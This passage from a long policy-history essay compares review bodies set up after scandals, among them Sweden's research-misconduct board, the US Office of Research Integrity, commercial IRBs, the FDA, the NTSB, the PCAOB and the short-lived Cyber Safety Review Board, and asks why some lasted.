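
In January 2016 Swedish public television broadcast a three-part documentary by Bosse Lindquist, with footage of the patients and their families. Hamsten resigned the next month, and the institute dismissed Macchiarini in March. In 2018 the institute reversed its earlier decision and found him and six co-authors guilty of misconduct. One of the six was Karl-Henrik Grinnemo, who had helped expose him. An appeal court convicted Macchiarini of gross assault in 2023.

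The reform began more than three months before the documentary aired, when the government appointed an inquiry into research misconduct on 1 October 2015, about five weeks after Hamsten cleared Macchiarini. The inquiry's report, Oredlighetsutredningen's *Ny ordning för att främja god sed och hantera oredlighet i forskning* (2017), explains why universities had lost trust. They investigated their own staff, used different definitions of misconduct and seldom consulted the national expert group. Only about half had ever handled a case. Between 2010 and 2015 they investigated 110 allegations and established misconduct in 16.

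The inquiry considered keeping university investigations under stricter rules or adding a national appeals board, but preferred to give every case to an independent agency. It also examined how Denmark, Norway and Finland handled such cases, which gave it working examples. The broadcast probably made the proposal harder to shelve, but it did not prompt the government's search for one, which had already begun.

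### The Swedish board at work

Sweden's National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct (Npof) opened in January 2020, a year later than the inquiry had proposed. *Country Report Sweden*, from the European Network of Research Integrity Offices (ENRIO), says legislators deliberately gave the work to a central agency instead of the research institutions. The Swedish Government's bill required universities to refer suspected misconduct to the board, which could also act on complaints from individuals or on information it had found elsewhere. The inquiry had proposed that a judge chair the board, and that the board have access to data and premises and the power to issue orders backed by fines.

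A worried employee can therefore go straight to the board without persuading a vice-chancellor. Of the 32 cases the board received in 2024, 19 came from individuals and 13 from research organisations, according to Uppsala University's *Fewer research misconduct cases but recurrent patterns remain* (2025). Officials had expected about 15 cases a year, but the board received 46 in 2020, as Universitetsläraren reported in *More found guilty of research misconduct* (2023). The board found four researchers guilty in 2020, two in 2021 and seven in 2022. Npof's *Årlig rapport 2024* records 11 decisions that found misconduct and 16 that cleared the accused.

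People the board finds guilty can appeal through three levels of court, which protects them but takes time. In April 2024 the board decided that a professor at Halmstad had deliberately plagiarised a student's report. The decision became final only in 2025, and the vice-chancellor then asked another body whether it justified dismissal, according to Halmstad University's *Misconduct in research is handed over to the Government Disciplinary Board* (2025). The misconduct board cannot punish anyone. Universities were still sending it cases in December 2025, when the University of Borås announced one in *Report of research misconduct* (2025). In August 2026 it was advertising for a lawyer to handle its court cases.

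The board can investigate only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, so it could examine whether Macchiarini had been honest in his papers but not whether he should have operated. Private companies are also outside the system. The inquiry considered including them but decided that requiring them to report suspicions and hand over research data would intrude too far on the freedom to run a business. Companies carry out a large share of Swedish research and development, and their employees have no equivalent body to report suspected misconduct to.

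### The US misconduct office

The United States had created a misconduct office three decades earlier. In 1981 Representative Al Gore held hearings on several cases of invented data at leading medical schools. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, told him that the problem was greatly exaggerated and that science could correct itself. Congress nevertheless passed a law in 1985 requiring institutions that wanted Public Health Service money to have a procedure for investigating fraud. At further hearings in 1988, universities and NIH were criticised for how they had treated people who reported fraud.

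In 1989 the government set up one misconduct office inside NIH and another in its parent department. In 1992 it merged them into the Office of Research Integrity, outside NIH, and Congress established the office in law the following year. In 1996 an appeals panel rejected all 19 of the office's charges against the biologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, after a decade-long dispute. Three years later the department decided to leave any federal fact-finding to its inspector general. The office now mainly reviews investigations that institutions have carried out themselves, an arrangement that Sweden abandoned.

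The Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 446 allegations, 147 new cases and 177 closures. Only two cases ended in a federal finding of misconduct. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) puts the usual number at about ten a year, calls this the lowest since at least 2006, and links the drop to staff cuts and changes of leadership. American institutions may have found more than two cases, because the office sometimes accepts a university's finding of misconduct without making its own. Still, the office handled more than ten times as many allegations as the Swedish board received cases in 2024, and made fewer than a fifth as many findings.

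### Jesse Gelsinger

In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disorder, joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors injected a modified virus into his liver, and he died four days later. The trial's purpose was to find a safe dose for later patients, so it could not have cured him.

Federal inspectors found that the researchers had treated him even though his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit, and that they had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form he signed did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar treatment. James Wilson, who ran the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company with a financial interest in the research, and the university held shares in it. The trial had passed several layers of review, including the university's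 IRB.

Reporters and officials looked beyond the one university and found that researchers using similar viruses had recorded 691 serious adverse events (serious health problems during a trial) but had reported only 39 of them to NIH as the rules required. Gelsinger's father testified to the Senate. Members of Congress introduced bills to extend federal protection to all research on people, whoever paid for it, but none became law.

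The main institutional change came in June 2000, when the health department replaced NIH's office for protecting research subjects with an Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) higher up in the department. A review panel had recommended the move three months before Gelsinger died. The move addressed a conflict of interest, since NIH had been supervising research that it also funded, but the new office took over an existing job. An independent accreditation body for research institutions followed in 2001, with voluntary membership. In 2019, NIH's public committee on gene therapy, which dated from the 1970s, lost its role in reviewing individual trials.

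### The Guatemala experiments

Susan Reverby, a historian who had written about the Tuskegee study, found records of other experiments in the papers of John Cutler, the official who had once lectured Peter Buxtun on Tuskegee's importance. Cutler had led these experiments in Guatemala between 1946 and 1948, where US government researchers deliberately exposed more than 1,300 prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers to syphilis and other sexually transmitted diseases. The US government apologised in October 2010, after Reverby's findings had reached officials.

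President Obama referred the matter to a bioethics commission he had created the year before. In 2011 the commission condemned the experiments and reviewed current safeguards. It recommended that the government compensate people injured in research and find systematic ways to test whether the safeguards work. Congress created no new body, and a court dismissed the Guatemalan victims' lawsuit against US officials. The commission stopped work in January 2017, and the next administration did not replace it. It had existed only by presidential order, and agencies of that kind had shorter lives in David Lewis's data.

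The experiments were at least as shocking as Tuskegee, but Cutler was dead, and most of the victims were dead or lived abroad. Officials could also point to the rules adopted in the sixty years since. The Tuskegee study was still running when Heller reported it in 1972, but these experiments had ended long before Reverby discovered them, so Congress had no ongoing study to stop.

### Review becomes a business

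IRBs kept approving research throughout these scandals, but who ran them changed. In 1981 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to require review of drug studies in private doctors' offices as well as hospitals. Doctors without a hospital board now needed one, and companies offered reviews for a fee. Drug companies also began to pay for more trials, and they wanted quick decisions from the boards. A federal rule that took effect in 2020 generally required each federally funded study at several sites to use a single board, and commercial boards already had experience reviewing such studies.

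The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, documented the growth of independent boards, those with no tie to a research institution, in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). They reviewed 25 per cent of the drug research in FDA's data in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021, though they made up only 2 per cent of all boards. Two groups backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, had bought many of their rivals and handled about 92 per cent of the independent boards' share, which works out to roughly 44 per cent of all the drug research in the data. The figures leave out medical devices and depend on voluntary reports, and the pandemic slowed university boards in 2020 and 2021, so the true share may differ somewhat.

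A commercial board earns money from the companies whose studies it reviews. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pressure for profit or speed could distract such boards from the risks to volunteers, and three thought for-profit boards might be more willing to approve a study to please a client. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) described the trend as a "private equity takeover".

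Commercial boards can fairly answer part of this criticism by pointing out that university boards also face a conflict of interest, because their employers get part of their income from research grants. University board members are mostly unpaid staff with other work to do. Four independent boards told GAO that they began reviewing a study within about a week, while three boards at institutions took between three and eight weeks. Experts praised the training and resources of the larger companies. Ten of the eleven organisations in GAO's sample had procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and five of the six independent ones barred people involved in running the business from sitting on the board. Federal rules do not require these practices, and GAO found no evidence that they make decisions more ethical.

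### The fictitious study

GAO had already tested the system undercover. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that investigators had invented a device company, a researcher with forged credentials and a product to help women heal after surgery. They sent the study plan to three independent boards. One approved it unanimously after minor edits, and its minutes described the study as "probably very safe". The board had accepted a false statement that FDA had already cleared the device, which it could have disproved by searching FDA's public database.

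The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Investigators had chosen the three boards because their paperwork looked light, so the result is weak evidence of how often boards fail. It does show that a company turned away by a careful board could look for a more lenient one. Coast IRB of Colorado, which approved the study, announced its closure within weeks, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

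The investigators also invented a review board, gave it a mailbox as its address, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan for a study involving surgery, and five others made enquiries. The health department registered the fake board and approved the fake device company's promise to follow the ethics rules. That approval would have let the company apply for federal research money. The law required officials to consider whether the board was adequate, but OHRP's director said that doing so would take more staff. The office later added notices to its website that registration did not mean it had judged a board competent.

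### Who inspects the boards

Fourteen years later, GAO found that OHRP had about 21 staff, three or four of whom were responsible for compliance. OHRP had completed 88 inspections between 2010 and 2021, about seven a year, reaching less than 1 per cent of the boards it oversaw annually. FDA averaged 133 inspections a year. Neither agency had worked out how many inspections it needed to do. Until 2018, OHRP had thought its authority over independent boards was unclear. It finished its first routine inspection of one in 2022 and found violations.

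The two agencies' results are hard to reconcile. FDA found serious violations in only 4 per cent of its inspections overall and 7 per cent of those at independent boards. OHRP inspected fewer boards in more depth and found boards breaking the rules in 52 per cent of its routine inspections. OHRP imposed no restrictions on any board or institution during those twelve years. The agencies also relied partly on unreliable numbers to choose where to inspect. One organisation with eight boards had reported its total number of studies for each board, which made every board look eight times as busy as the average.

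Later updates from GAO describe slow progress. FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years. Inspecting all boards that often would take more than 300 inspections a year, three times what its resources allow. At the end of 2025, three of GAO's four recommendations were still open, and OHRP said that staff cuts were hindering its work.

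### Do IRBs protect people?

Nobody has shown how much harm the boards prevent. The health department's inspector general asked for ways to measure this in 1998, and Obama's commission asked again in 2011. Officials met to discuss the question in 2023 and 2024 but adopted no new measure. The meetings were enough for GAO to close its fourth recommendation. A research consortium hosted by the University of Pennsylvania is trying to develop measures, and its page *The Problem* calls such work "long overdue".

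Review boards are hard to judge by how trials turn out, partly because several people share responsibility for a volunteer's safety. A trial may go well because of a careful doctor, or badly because the researchers ignored a sound plan that the board had approved. Experts also disagree about what counts as a failure. In a trial that began in 2004, doctors gave premature babies higher or lower levels of oxygen, both within the accepted range. The lower level reduced eye disease, but more of the babies who received it died. OHRP decided in 2013 that the lead university's board had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks. Many researchers objected that both levels were ordinary care. The office suspended its action until it could write clearer guidance, which was still unfinished in January 2023.

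Defenders of IRBs can fairly point out that the boards' most important effects would go unrecorded. Researchers who expect a board to ask about consent may never propose a study like Green's, and boards change most of the plans they receive. Two of the three boards that GAO tested caught a dangerous proposal. Conflicts of interest among university board members also seem to have become less serious. The share of members with conflicts who admitted that they did not always disclose them fell from 45 per cent in a 2005 survey to 20 per cent in a 2015 study.

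These are reasons to keep the boards, but they cannot establish whether one board protects people better than another. That matters more now that sponsors can choose among boards and pay for the review. Sponsors can easily compare boards on speed and price, but nobody can compare them on protection, so a board that spends longer on a difficult study has little evidence that the extra time helped.

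### Why the outcomes differed

| Exposure | Main new arrangement | Time taken | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fraud hearings, 1981 | Federal misconduct office | 8 years; 12 to a statutory office | Operating; two findings in 2025 |
| *Metro* article, 1987 | Health and Disability Commissioner | 7 years | Operating |
| Gelsinger's death, 1999 | Existing office moved and renamed | 9 months | Operating with few inspectors |
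| Guatemala disclosure, 2010 | None | – | Bioethics commission closed in 2017 |
| Macchiarini documentary, 2016 | National misconduct board | 4 years | Operating |

The quickest response in the table was also among the weakest. Ministers can move an office in months, but drafting a law, finding a budget and getting a bill through parliament takes years. The New Zealand and Swedish reforms survived that wait because a judge or a government inquiry had written down a specific plan. In both countries the institution had also handled its own doctors' warnings and let the accused man carry on, so it was hard to argue that it should keep handling such warnings itself. After Gelsinger's death, by contrast, several federal agencies were already responsible for such trials, and reorganising them seemed adequate.

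Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. New Zealand and Sweden are also small countries with public health systems and parliaments in which a government can usually pass its bills, while the American reforms had to pass Congress. But the US misconduct office shows that Congress can create a review body when members keep raising a subject for a decade.

The later history of the American bodies also shows that survival is a weak measure of durability. Congress never abolished the misconduct office or the IRB system, and their legal powers are largely intact. But the misconduct office no longer runs its own investigations, and paying clients now choose who reviews much of the country's drug research. The laws that protect these bodies from closure do not set a minimum number of inspectors, so an administration can weaken the bodies through ordinary budget and staffing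 decisions that attract little public attention.

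## Government review bodies for competing firms, 1937 to 2025

A university that ignores its ethics board risks losing its federal grants. Companies that sell medicines, flights or audits don't depend on grants, so governments have needed another way to pressure them. Competition makes this harder, because a company that stops to test a product may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a company that admits a mistake gives its rivals something to use against it. The United States has set up review bodies for medicines, air transport, company audits and cybersecurity. The first three still operate, but the cybersecurity body lost all its members in January 2025, three years after it started work.

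### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections. Its pharmacist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and had checked the mixture only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. The FDA counts 107 deaths, many of them children. As Cavers explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, officials recovered almost all of the 240 gallons the company had shipped, but the law did not require anyone to test a medicine before selling it. Officials could intervene only because the product was sold as an "elixir", which is supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none.

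A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since June 1933. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft it, blamed the press for the public's lack of interest. Publishers feared for their advertising revenue, and the *New York Times* mentioned the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The Senate passed a version in 1935. It failed the next year, when the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA police even health-related advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, and the House had not acted on it when people began to die.

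FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act* credits the public outcry with pushing the bill through Congress. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) says most of the arguments were over by 1937. According to Cavers, however, Congress settled the advertising dispute only in March 1938, when it gave control to the Federal Trade Commission. Apple growers, who disliked limits on insecticide residue, then persuaded the House to make the new rules so easy to challenge in court that the agriculture secretary said he would rather keep the old law. A last-minute compromise saved the bill. Cavers, who admitted his bias, thought that some new law had been likely all along.

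The deaths had a clearer effect on what the law contained. Versions of the bill written before the deaths would have let the FDA act only against products already on sale, and Cavers thought the disaster could have happened even if Congress had passed one of them. Before the end of 1937, Senator Royal Copeland, the bill's sponsor, proposed requiring companies to get a government finding on safety before selling a new drug. Congress put a similar clause into the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938. Lawmakers could add the clause quickly because they had a nearly finished bill to attach it to.

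### Morton Mintz and the 1962 amendments

Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a new drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed period, normally 60 days. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer handling the application, repeatedly sent it back for better evidence of safety, which restarted the review period each time. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug, which doctors had linked to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, most Americans still knew nothing about it eight months later.

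According to an FDA history, Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, at first because of its prices. His bill would have required companies to prove in controlled trials that their drugs worked, and encouraged price competition. In June 1962 his opponents gutted it at a meeting nobody had told him about. After that, one of his aides tipped off *The Washington Post* about Kelsey. Morton Mintz, the reporter assigned to the story, recalled in Nieman Reports that he had never written about prescription drugs before.

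Mintz's story ran on 15 July 1962 under a headline that, in his later reprint, called Kelsey a "heroine". Seventeen days later, a Senate hearing revealed that Merrell had given doctors 2.5 million "experimental" thalidomide pills. Mintz puts the number of American babies harmed by them at ten. New Zealand Press Association's *Kefauver Alleges Inadequate Tests Of Thalidomide* reported that by 31 July Kefauver was telling fellow senators that the FDA's files on the drug proved the need for his bill. Congress restored the bill's testing requirements and passed it in October. The law required companies to wait for the FDA's approval and show that a drug was effective as well as safe. It left out the pricing proposals, which the industry had hated most.

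The main new requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with the scandal. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, and nobody doubted that the drug worked as a sedative. Kefauver's staff had a bill in trouble and found a story that could save it, much as Kingdon thought policy entrepreneurs behave. Mintz has an interest in making his own article seem important, but the FDA also says thalidomide gave "new impetus" to an existing bill.

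The FDA has great power over drug companies because they can't sell a new medicine without its approval. They must therefore give it their trial results, and their rivals face the same delay. Its reliance on industry fees may be a weakness. Companies have paid these fees since 1992 to speed up reviews, and Congress renews them every five years after the FDA has negotiated with the industry. Mintz considers the fees a cause of lax oversight, and cites a *Los Angeles Times* investigation that found the agency had become the industry's partner. Companies withdrew 13 dangerous drugs in the decade to 2002. But the fees also paid for more reviewers, and the number of withdrawals alone is not enough to tell whether the FDA had become less careful.

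### The first crash board, 1938 to 1940

Copeland also had a part in the first independent air crash board. In May 1935 Senator Bronson Cutting died in the crash of a TWA airliner. The Bureau of Air Commerce investigated such crashes, although it also ran the radio beacons that guided the aircraft. Time's *The Cabinet Vidal Out* reported that critics accused the bureau's director, Eugene Vidal, of whitewashing his subordinates. Copeland led a Senate inquiry at which witnesses spent five days condemning the bureau almost unanimously, according to Time's *Transport Safety Search*.

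According to *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)*, Roosevelt still opposed an independent aviation authority in summer 1937. He later changed his mind and signed the aviation law two days before the drug Act. The aviation law set up a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes the board as meant to work entirely free of pressure from the industry or the government.

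Congress had created the board by statute, but it had also let the president merge agencies unless both houses objected. *Reorganization Plan No. 4* (1940) abolished the members' offices and gave their work to a new Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules. In *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans*, Roosevelt (1940) complained of friction inside the old board and promised savings. He also called the old board "helpless to take positive steps" against future accidents because it could only make recommendations. The House voted against the plan, but the Senate did not, so it took effect.

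Airlines had liked the old board. Time's *Transport Confession* reported that they had gone 15 months without an accident before the reorganisation and had four fatal ones soon after it. This is weak evidence against the reorganisation, though Time relied on it. In one of the four crashes, a radio beacon near Salt Lake City had malfunctioned three hours earlier, and none of the four government operators assigned to monitor it had noticed. The loss of three crash investigators can hardly explain that. The new board itself published these embarrassing details.

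### How the NTSB left the transport department

The Civil Aeronautics Board investigated crashes until 1967, when a new Department of Transportation took in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1966) listed keeping crash investigation separate from the operating agency among the main issues at its hearings. Congress therefore created the five-member National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which it placed inside the department for administrative convenience but told to work independently.

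This left room for pressure, which the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974) describes. In October 1970 the FAA's two most senior officials asked to revise the board's reports before publication. They objected to a draft that partly blamed the FAA for a 1969 collision that killed more than 80 people. The board refused, but its chair, John Reed, did not tell the Senate about the request. Under pressure from White House aides, Reed also forced out the board's executive director, a Democrat. The director's duties went to a former aide to a Republican senator, who had no experience in aviation safety and told the staff that the board was not independent.

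In March 1973 a department official warned Reed that Republican members might be "disciplined" if the annual report again questioned the board's place in the department. The senators asked all the members what had happened and printed their letters. One member, William Haley, confirmed the threat and said he had also heard that the board should avoid criticising the FAA in public. Isabel Burgess said nobody had used the word "discipline" to her. Reed admitted passing on the warning but said the official had later told him to ignore it. The members who addressed the point denied that anyone had influenced their crash findings. The letters support the committee's charge of political pressure, though the most serious pressure concerned the annual report.

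The budget office and the transport department wanted to keep the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) inside the department. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15223 Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1975) records that they also opposed a plan for the board to argue for safety at other agencies' hearings. Congress dropped that plan but kept a clause allowing the board to send its budget request to Congress and the president at the same time. President Ford called the clause "unacceptable" but signed the bill in January 1975. The law made the NTSB a separate agency and allowed no more than three of its five members to belong to the same party.

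The board gained its independence largely because its members told a Senate committee about private conversations, after seven years of operation had revealed weaknesses in its original design. No single crash or newspaper exposé explains this law.

### How an NTSB investigation works

After a serious accident, an airline must notify the NTSB immediately and preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders. Investigators can take custody of wreckage, enter premises, copy records and subpoena documents or testimony. The investigator in charge divides the work among specialist groups for areas such as engines, weather and air traffic control. The board also invites outside organisations to take part as "parties". These normally include the airline, the manufacturer and the unions, and always include the FAA. Parties may send engineers but not lawyers or insurers. The board's own staff write the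 analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause.

The party system gives investigators quick access to people who know the aircraft, but it also brings in people whose employers may be at fault. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* notes that some experts would prefer the board to rely more on government laboratories and universities.

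The board's handling of Boeing shows how it deals with this conflict. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 shortly after take-off. Two months later Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, told senators that Boeing had not named the workers who dealt with such panels. Boeing supplied the names the same day. After the company briefed reporters about the case in June, the board cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's files. According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The board blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and listed the FAA's ineffective enforcement as a contributing cause.

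Neither the company nor the regulator can block such a finding. The board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and later opens a public file of the factual evidence. In major cases, members debate and vote on the final report at a public meeting. The law forbids releasing cockpit audio, but the board can publish a transcript. Nobody may use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so a company has somewhat less to fear from cooperating.

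The NTSB cannot make anyone follow its recommendations, a limit Roosevelt had cited as a reason for closing the Air Safety Board. NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) states that the board has no power to regulate or to begin enforcement action. The board is kept out of rule-making so that it does not have to decide whether its own safety rules caused a crash. The transport secretary must still answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days, which puts any refusal on record.

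Recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed. This is a good record for a body with no enforcement powers, but the figure counts trivial and important advice equally. It also leaves out the 1,143 recommendations still open in September 2025, and some recipients would have made the changes anyway.

### Near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

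The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its analysts remove identifying details before publishing anything. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received more than two million reports. Because readers can't tell which airline was involved, airlines can learn from a competitor's mistake but can't use it in their advertising.

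Good data can go unused. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found 15,214 cases in official data since October 2021 of helicopters and airliners coming close to each other there. The FAA had not changed the helicopter route before the collision. It restricted the route afterward, and in March the NTSB issued urgent recommendations to keep helicopters and airliners apart.

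### Enron and the audit board

Company auditors have an unusual conflict of interest because the companies they examine pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Bethany McLean of *Fortune* questioned Enron's finances in March 2001, and Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the company's chairman in August that it might collapse in scandal. Enron went bankrupt in December. The next month Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about the audit.

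Enron alone might have produced a weaker reform. The House passed a mild bill in April 2002, when the profession's own oversight body was already closing down. A stricter bill from Senator Paul Sarbanes cleared committee on 18 June. A week later WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed an accounting fraud of $3.8 billion. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill by 97 votes to none in July, and President Bush signed the final Sarbanes–Oxley Act two weeks later. As with the 1938 drug bill, the drafting was already well advanced when the second disaster occurred.

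The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. A firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. It can demand their working papers, fine them and cancel their registration. Only two of its five members may be accountants.

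The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gets its money from mandatory fees, charged mostly to listed companies in proportion to their market value. An audit firm therefore cannot punish the board by withholding money. Nor can it leave the board's oversight without giving up its listed clients to competitors. The board publishes its inspection reports, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Firms have tried to evade the inspections. In 2018 prosecutors charged former PCAOB staff and partners at KPMG, one of the four largest firms, over leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect.

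In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. In June the official who interprets the Senate's rules advised that the abolition clause did not qualify. The clause would therefore have needed 60 votes, so the Republicans dropped it. The board's statute protected it only because of this procedural rule.

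The SEC had easier ways to change the board. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be free to dismiss the board's members. In July 2025 the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chair. The SEC also approves the board's budget and fees, and it cut the 2026 budget by about 9 per cent. Mandatory fees protect the board from the firms it inspects and from annual votes in Congress, but not from the SEC.

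### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after Russian hackers used software from SolarWinds to enter government networks. Biden wanted something like the NTSB for cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security launched the board in February 2022 with 15 part-time members. About half were officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and the rest came mostly from companies, including Google, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks. The board could ask companies for evidence but not subpoena it.

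The board's first two reports, on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software and on a group of young extortionists called Lapsus$, did not single out a major supplier for blame. Its third, in April 2024, blamed Microsoft for a 2023 break-in to the company's email service, in which hackers linked to China read the messages of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that the break-in "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also criticised the company for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the attack on its website for months. Google's Heather Adkins, the board's deputy chair, took no part in the review because Google competes with Microsoft.

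Microsoft cooperated, so the Cyber Safety Review Board could write a tough report without subpoena power. A company with more to hide could have refused. The board's members also had full-time jobs elsewhere. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing on these problems three months before the Microsoft report. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, told senators that a plane crash board built the same way would consist of the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer. She wanted full-time investigators with subpoena power, but opposed giving that power to the existing board because its industry members could use it against competitors.

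Others at the hearing saw some value in industry members. John Miller, of a trade association for technology companies, said some of its members thought security firms had knowledge the board needed, while others feared competitive bias. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that a board with no potential conflicts of interest would know too little about the systems it investigated. He suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to step aside. He also pointed out that the NTSB had taken about fifty years to reach its present form.

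The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the cybersecurity agency CISA, had drafted a law for the board, but Congress did not pass it. CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* would have let two-thirds of the federal members voting approve a subpoena. Industry members could have recommended one but not joined the deliberations or the vote. Regulators could not have used evidence a company volunteered to take action against that company. The homeland security secretary would still have appointed every member and decided how to share the reports with the public. The draft therefore dealt with rivalry between companies more carefully than with pressure from the government.

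On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed hacking campaign against US telephone companies, and never published a report on it. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* describes the dismissals as a way to cut costs and concentrate on national security. Because the dismissals covered every advisory committee, they are poor evidence that anyone wanted to stop this particular inquiry or punish the board for its report on Microsoft. Four Democratic senators asked the department to restore the board, but the department had not done so by the end of 2025.

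### Why three of the four survived

| Question | FDA (medicines) | NTSB | PCAOB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it, and who can abolish it? | Congress | Congress | Congress | The president |
| Who pays? | Congress and drug company fees | Congress | Mandatory fees, mainly from listed companies | Homeland Security |
| Who appoints its members or head? | The president, with Senate approval | The president, with Senate approval; party limit | The SEC, which can dismiss them | The homeland security secretary |
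| Can it compel evidence? | Yes; it can refuse approval | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, from registered firms | No |
| Can it publish without the firm's consent? | Yes, except trade secrets | Yes | Partly; some criticisms stay secret | Yes, through the department |

Legal basis is the most plausible explanation for the two bodies' different fates. One official ended the cyber board's work with a memo, whereas the House could not close the PCAOB without the Senate. Lewis's estimates are consistent with this. In that model, a commission without a statute, protected terms or party balance has a median life of just under five years and a more than one-in-three chance of ending within three. These figures are only a rough guide because the data exclude advisory bodies. The White House had also just changed parties, which further raised the risk of the board being ended.

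The Air Safety Board lasted only two years, even though it was established by statute. Roosevelt could close it because Congress had temporarily given him the power to reorganise agencies, which presidents have not had since the 1980s. The NTSB has operated for more than half a century although, like the Air Safety Board, it cannot enforce its recommendations. This suggests that a review body can survive without enforcement powers.

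A review body is probably more likely to last if companies need it to do business. A drug company needs the FDA's approval and an auditor of public companies needs to register with the PCAOB, so closing either body would mean finding someone else to do that work. No software company needed anything from the Cyber Safety Review Board. The NTSB doesn't license anyone either, but airlines depend on passengers' confidence, and a crash is more public than a stolen password. Few people noticed when the board's Salt Typhoon inquiry stopped, whereas an administration that halted a crash investigation would have to explain itself to the victims' families.

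The cases cannot show how much each of these differences mattered. The three survivors all have a basis in statute, their own staff and the power to compel evidence, all of which the cyber board lacked. It was also the youngest, so it may have closed because it hadn't had time to build support. Subpoena power might have improved its reports without helping it last longer. The way members are appointed doesn't clearly distinguish the survivors from the cyber board, since the SEC can replace the PCAOB's members almost as easily as the homeland security secretary replaced the cyber board's.

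Even the NTSB is less protected than the law suggests. In May 2025 Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, its Democratic vice chair, although the law sets five-year terms and allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NTSB says a hiring freeze and departures reduced its staff from 445 to 416 by that September. The agency kept investigating, and Congress had raised its annual funding from $129.3 million in 2023 to $145 million in 2025.

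## Industry-run review and the incentives of rivals, 1979 to 2020

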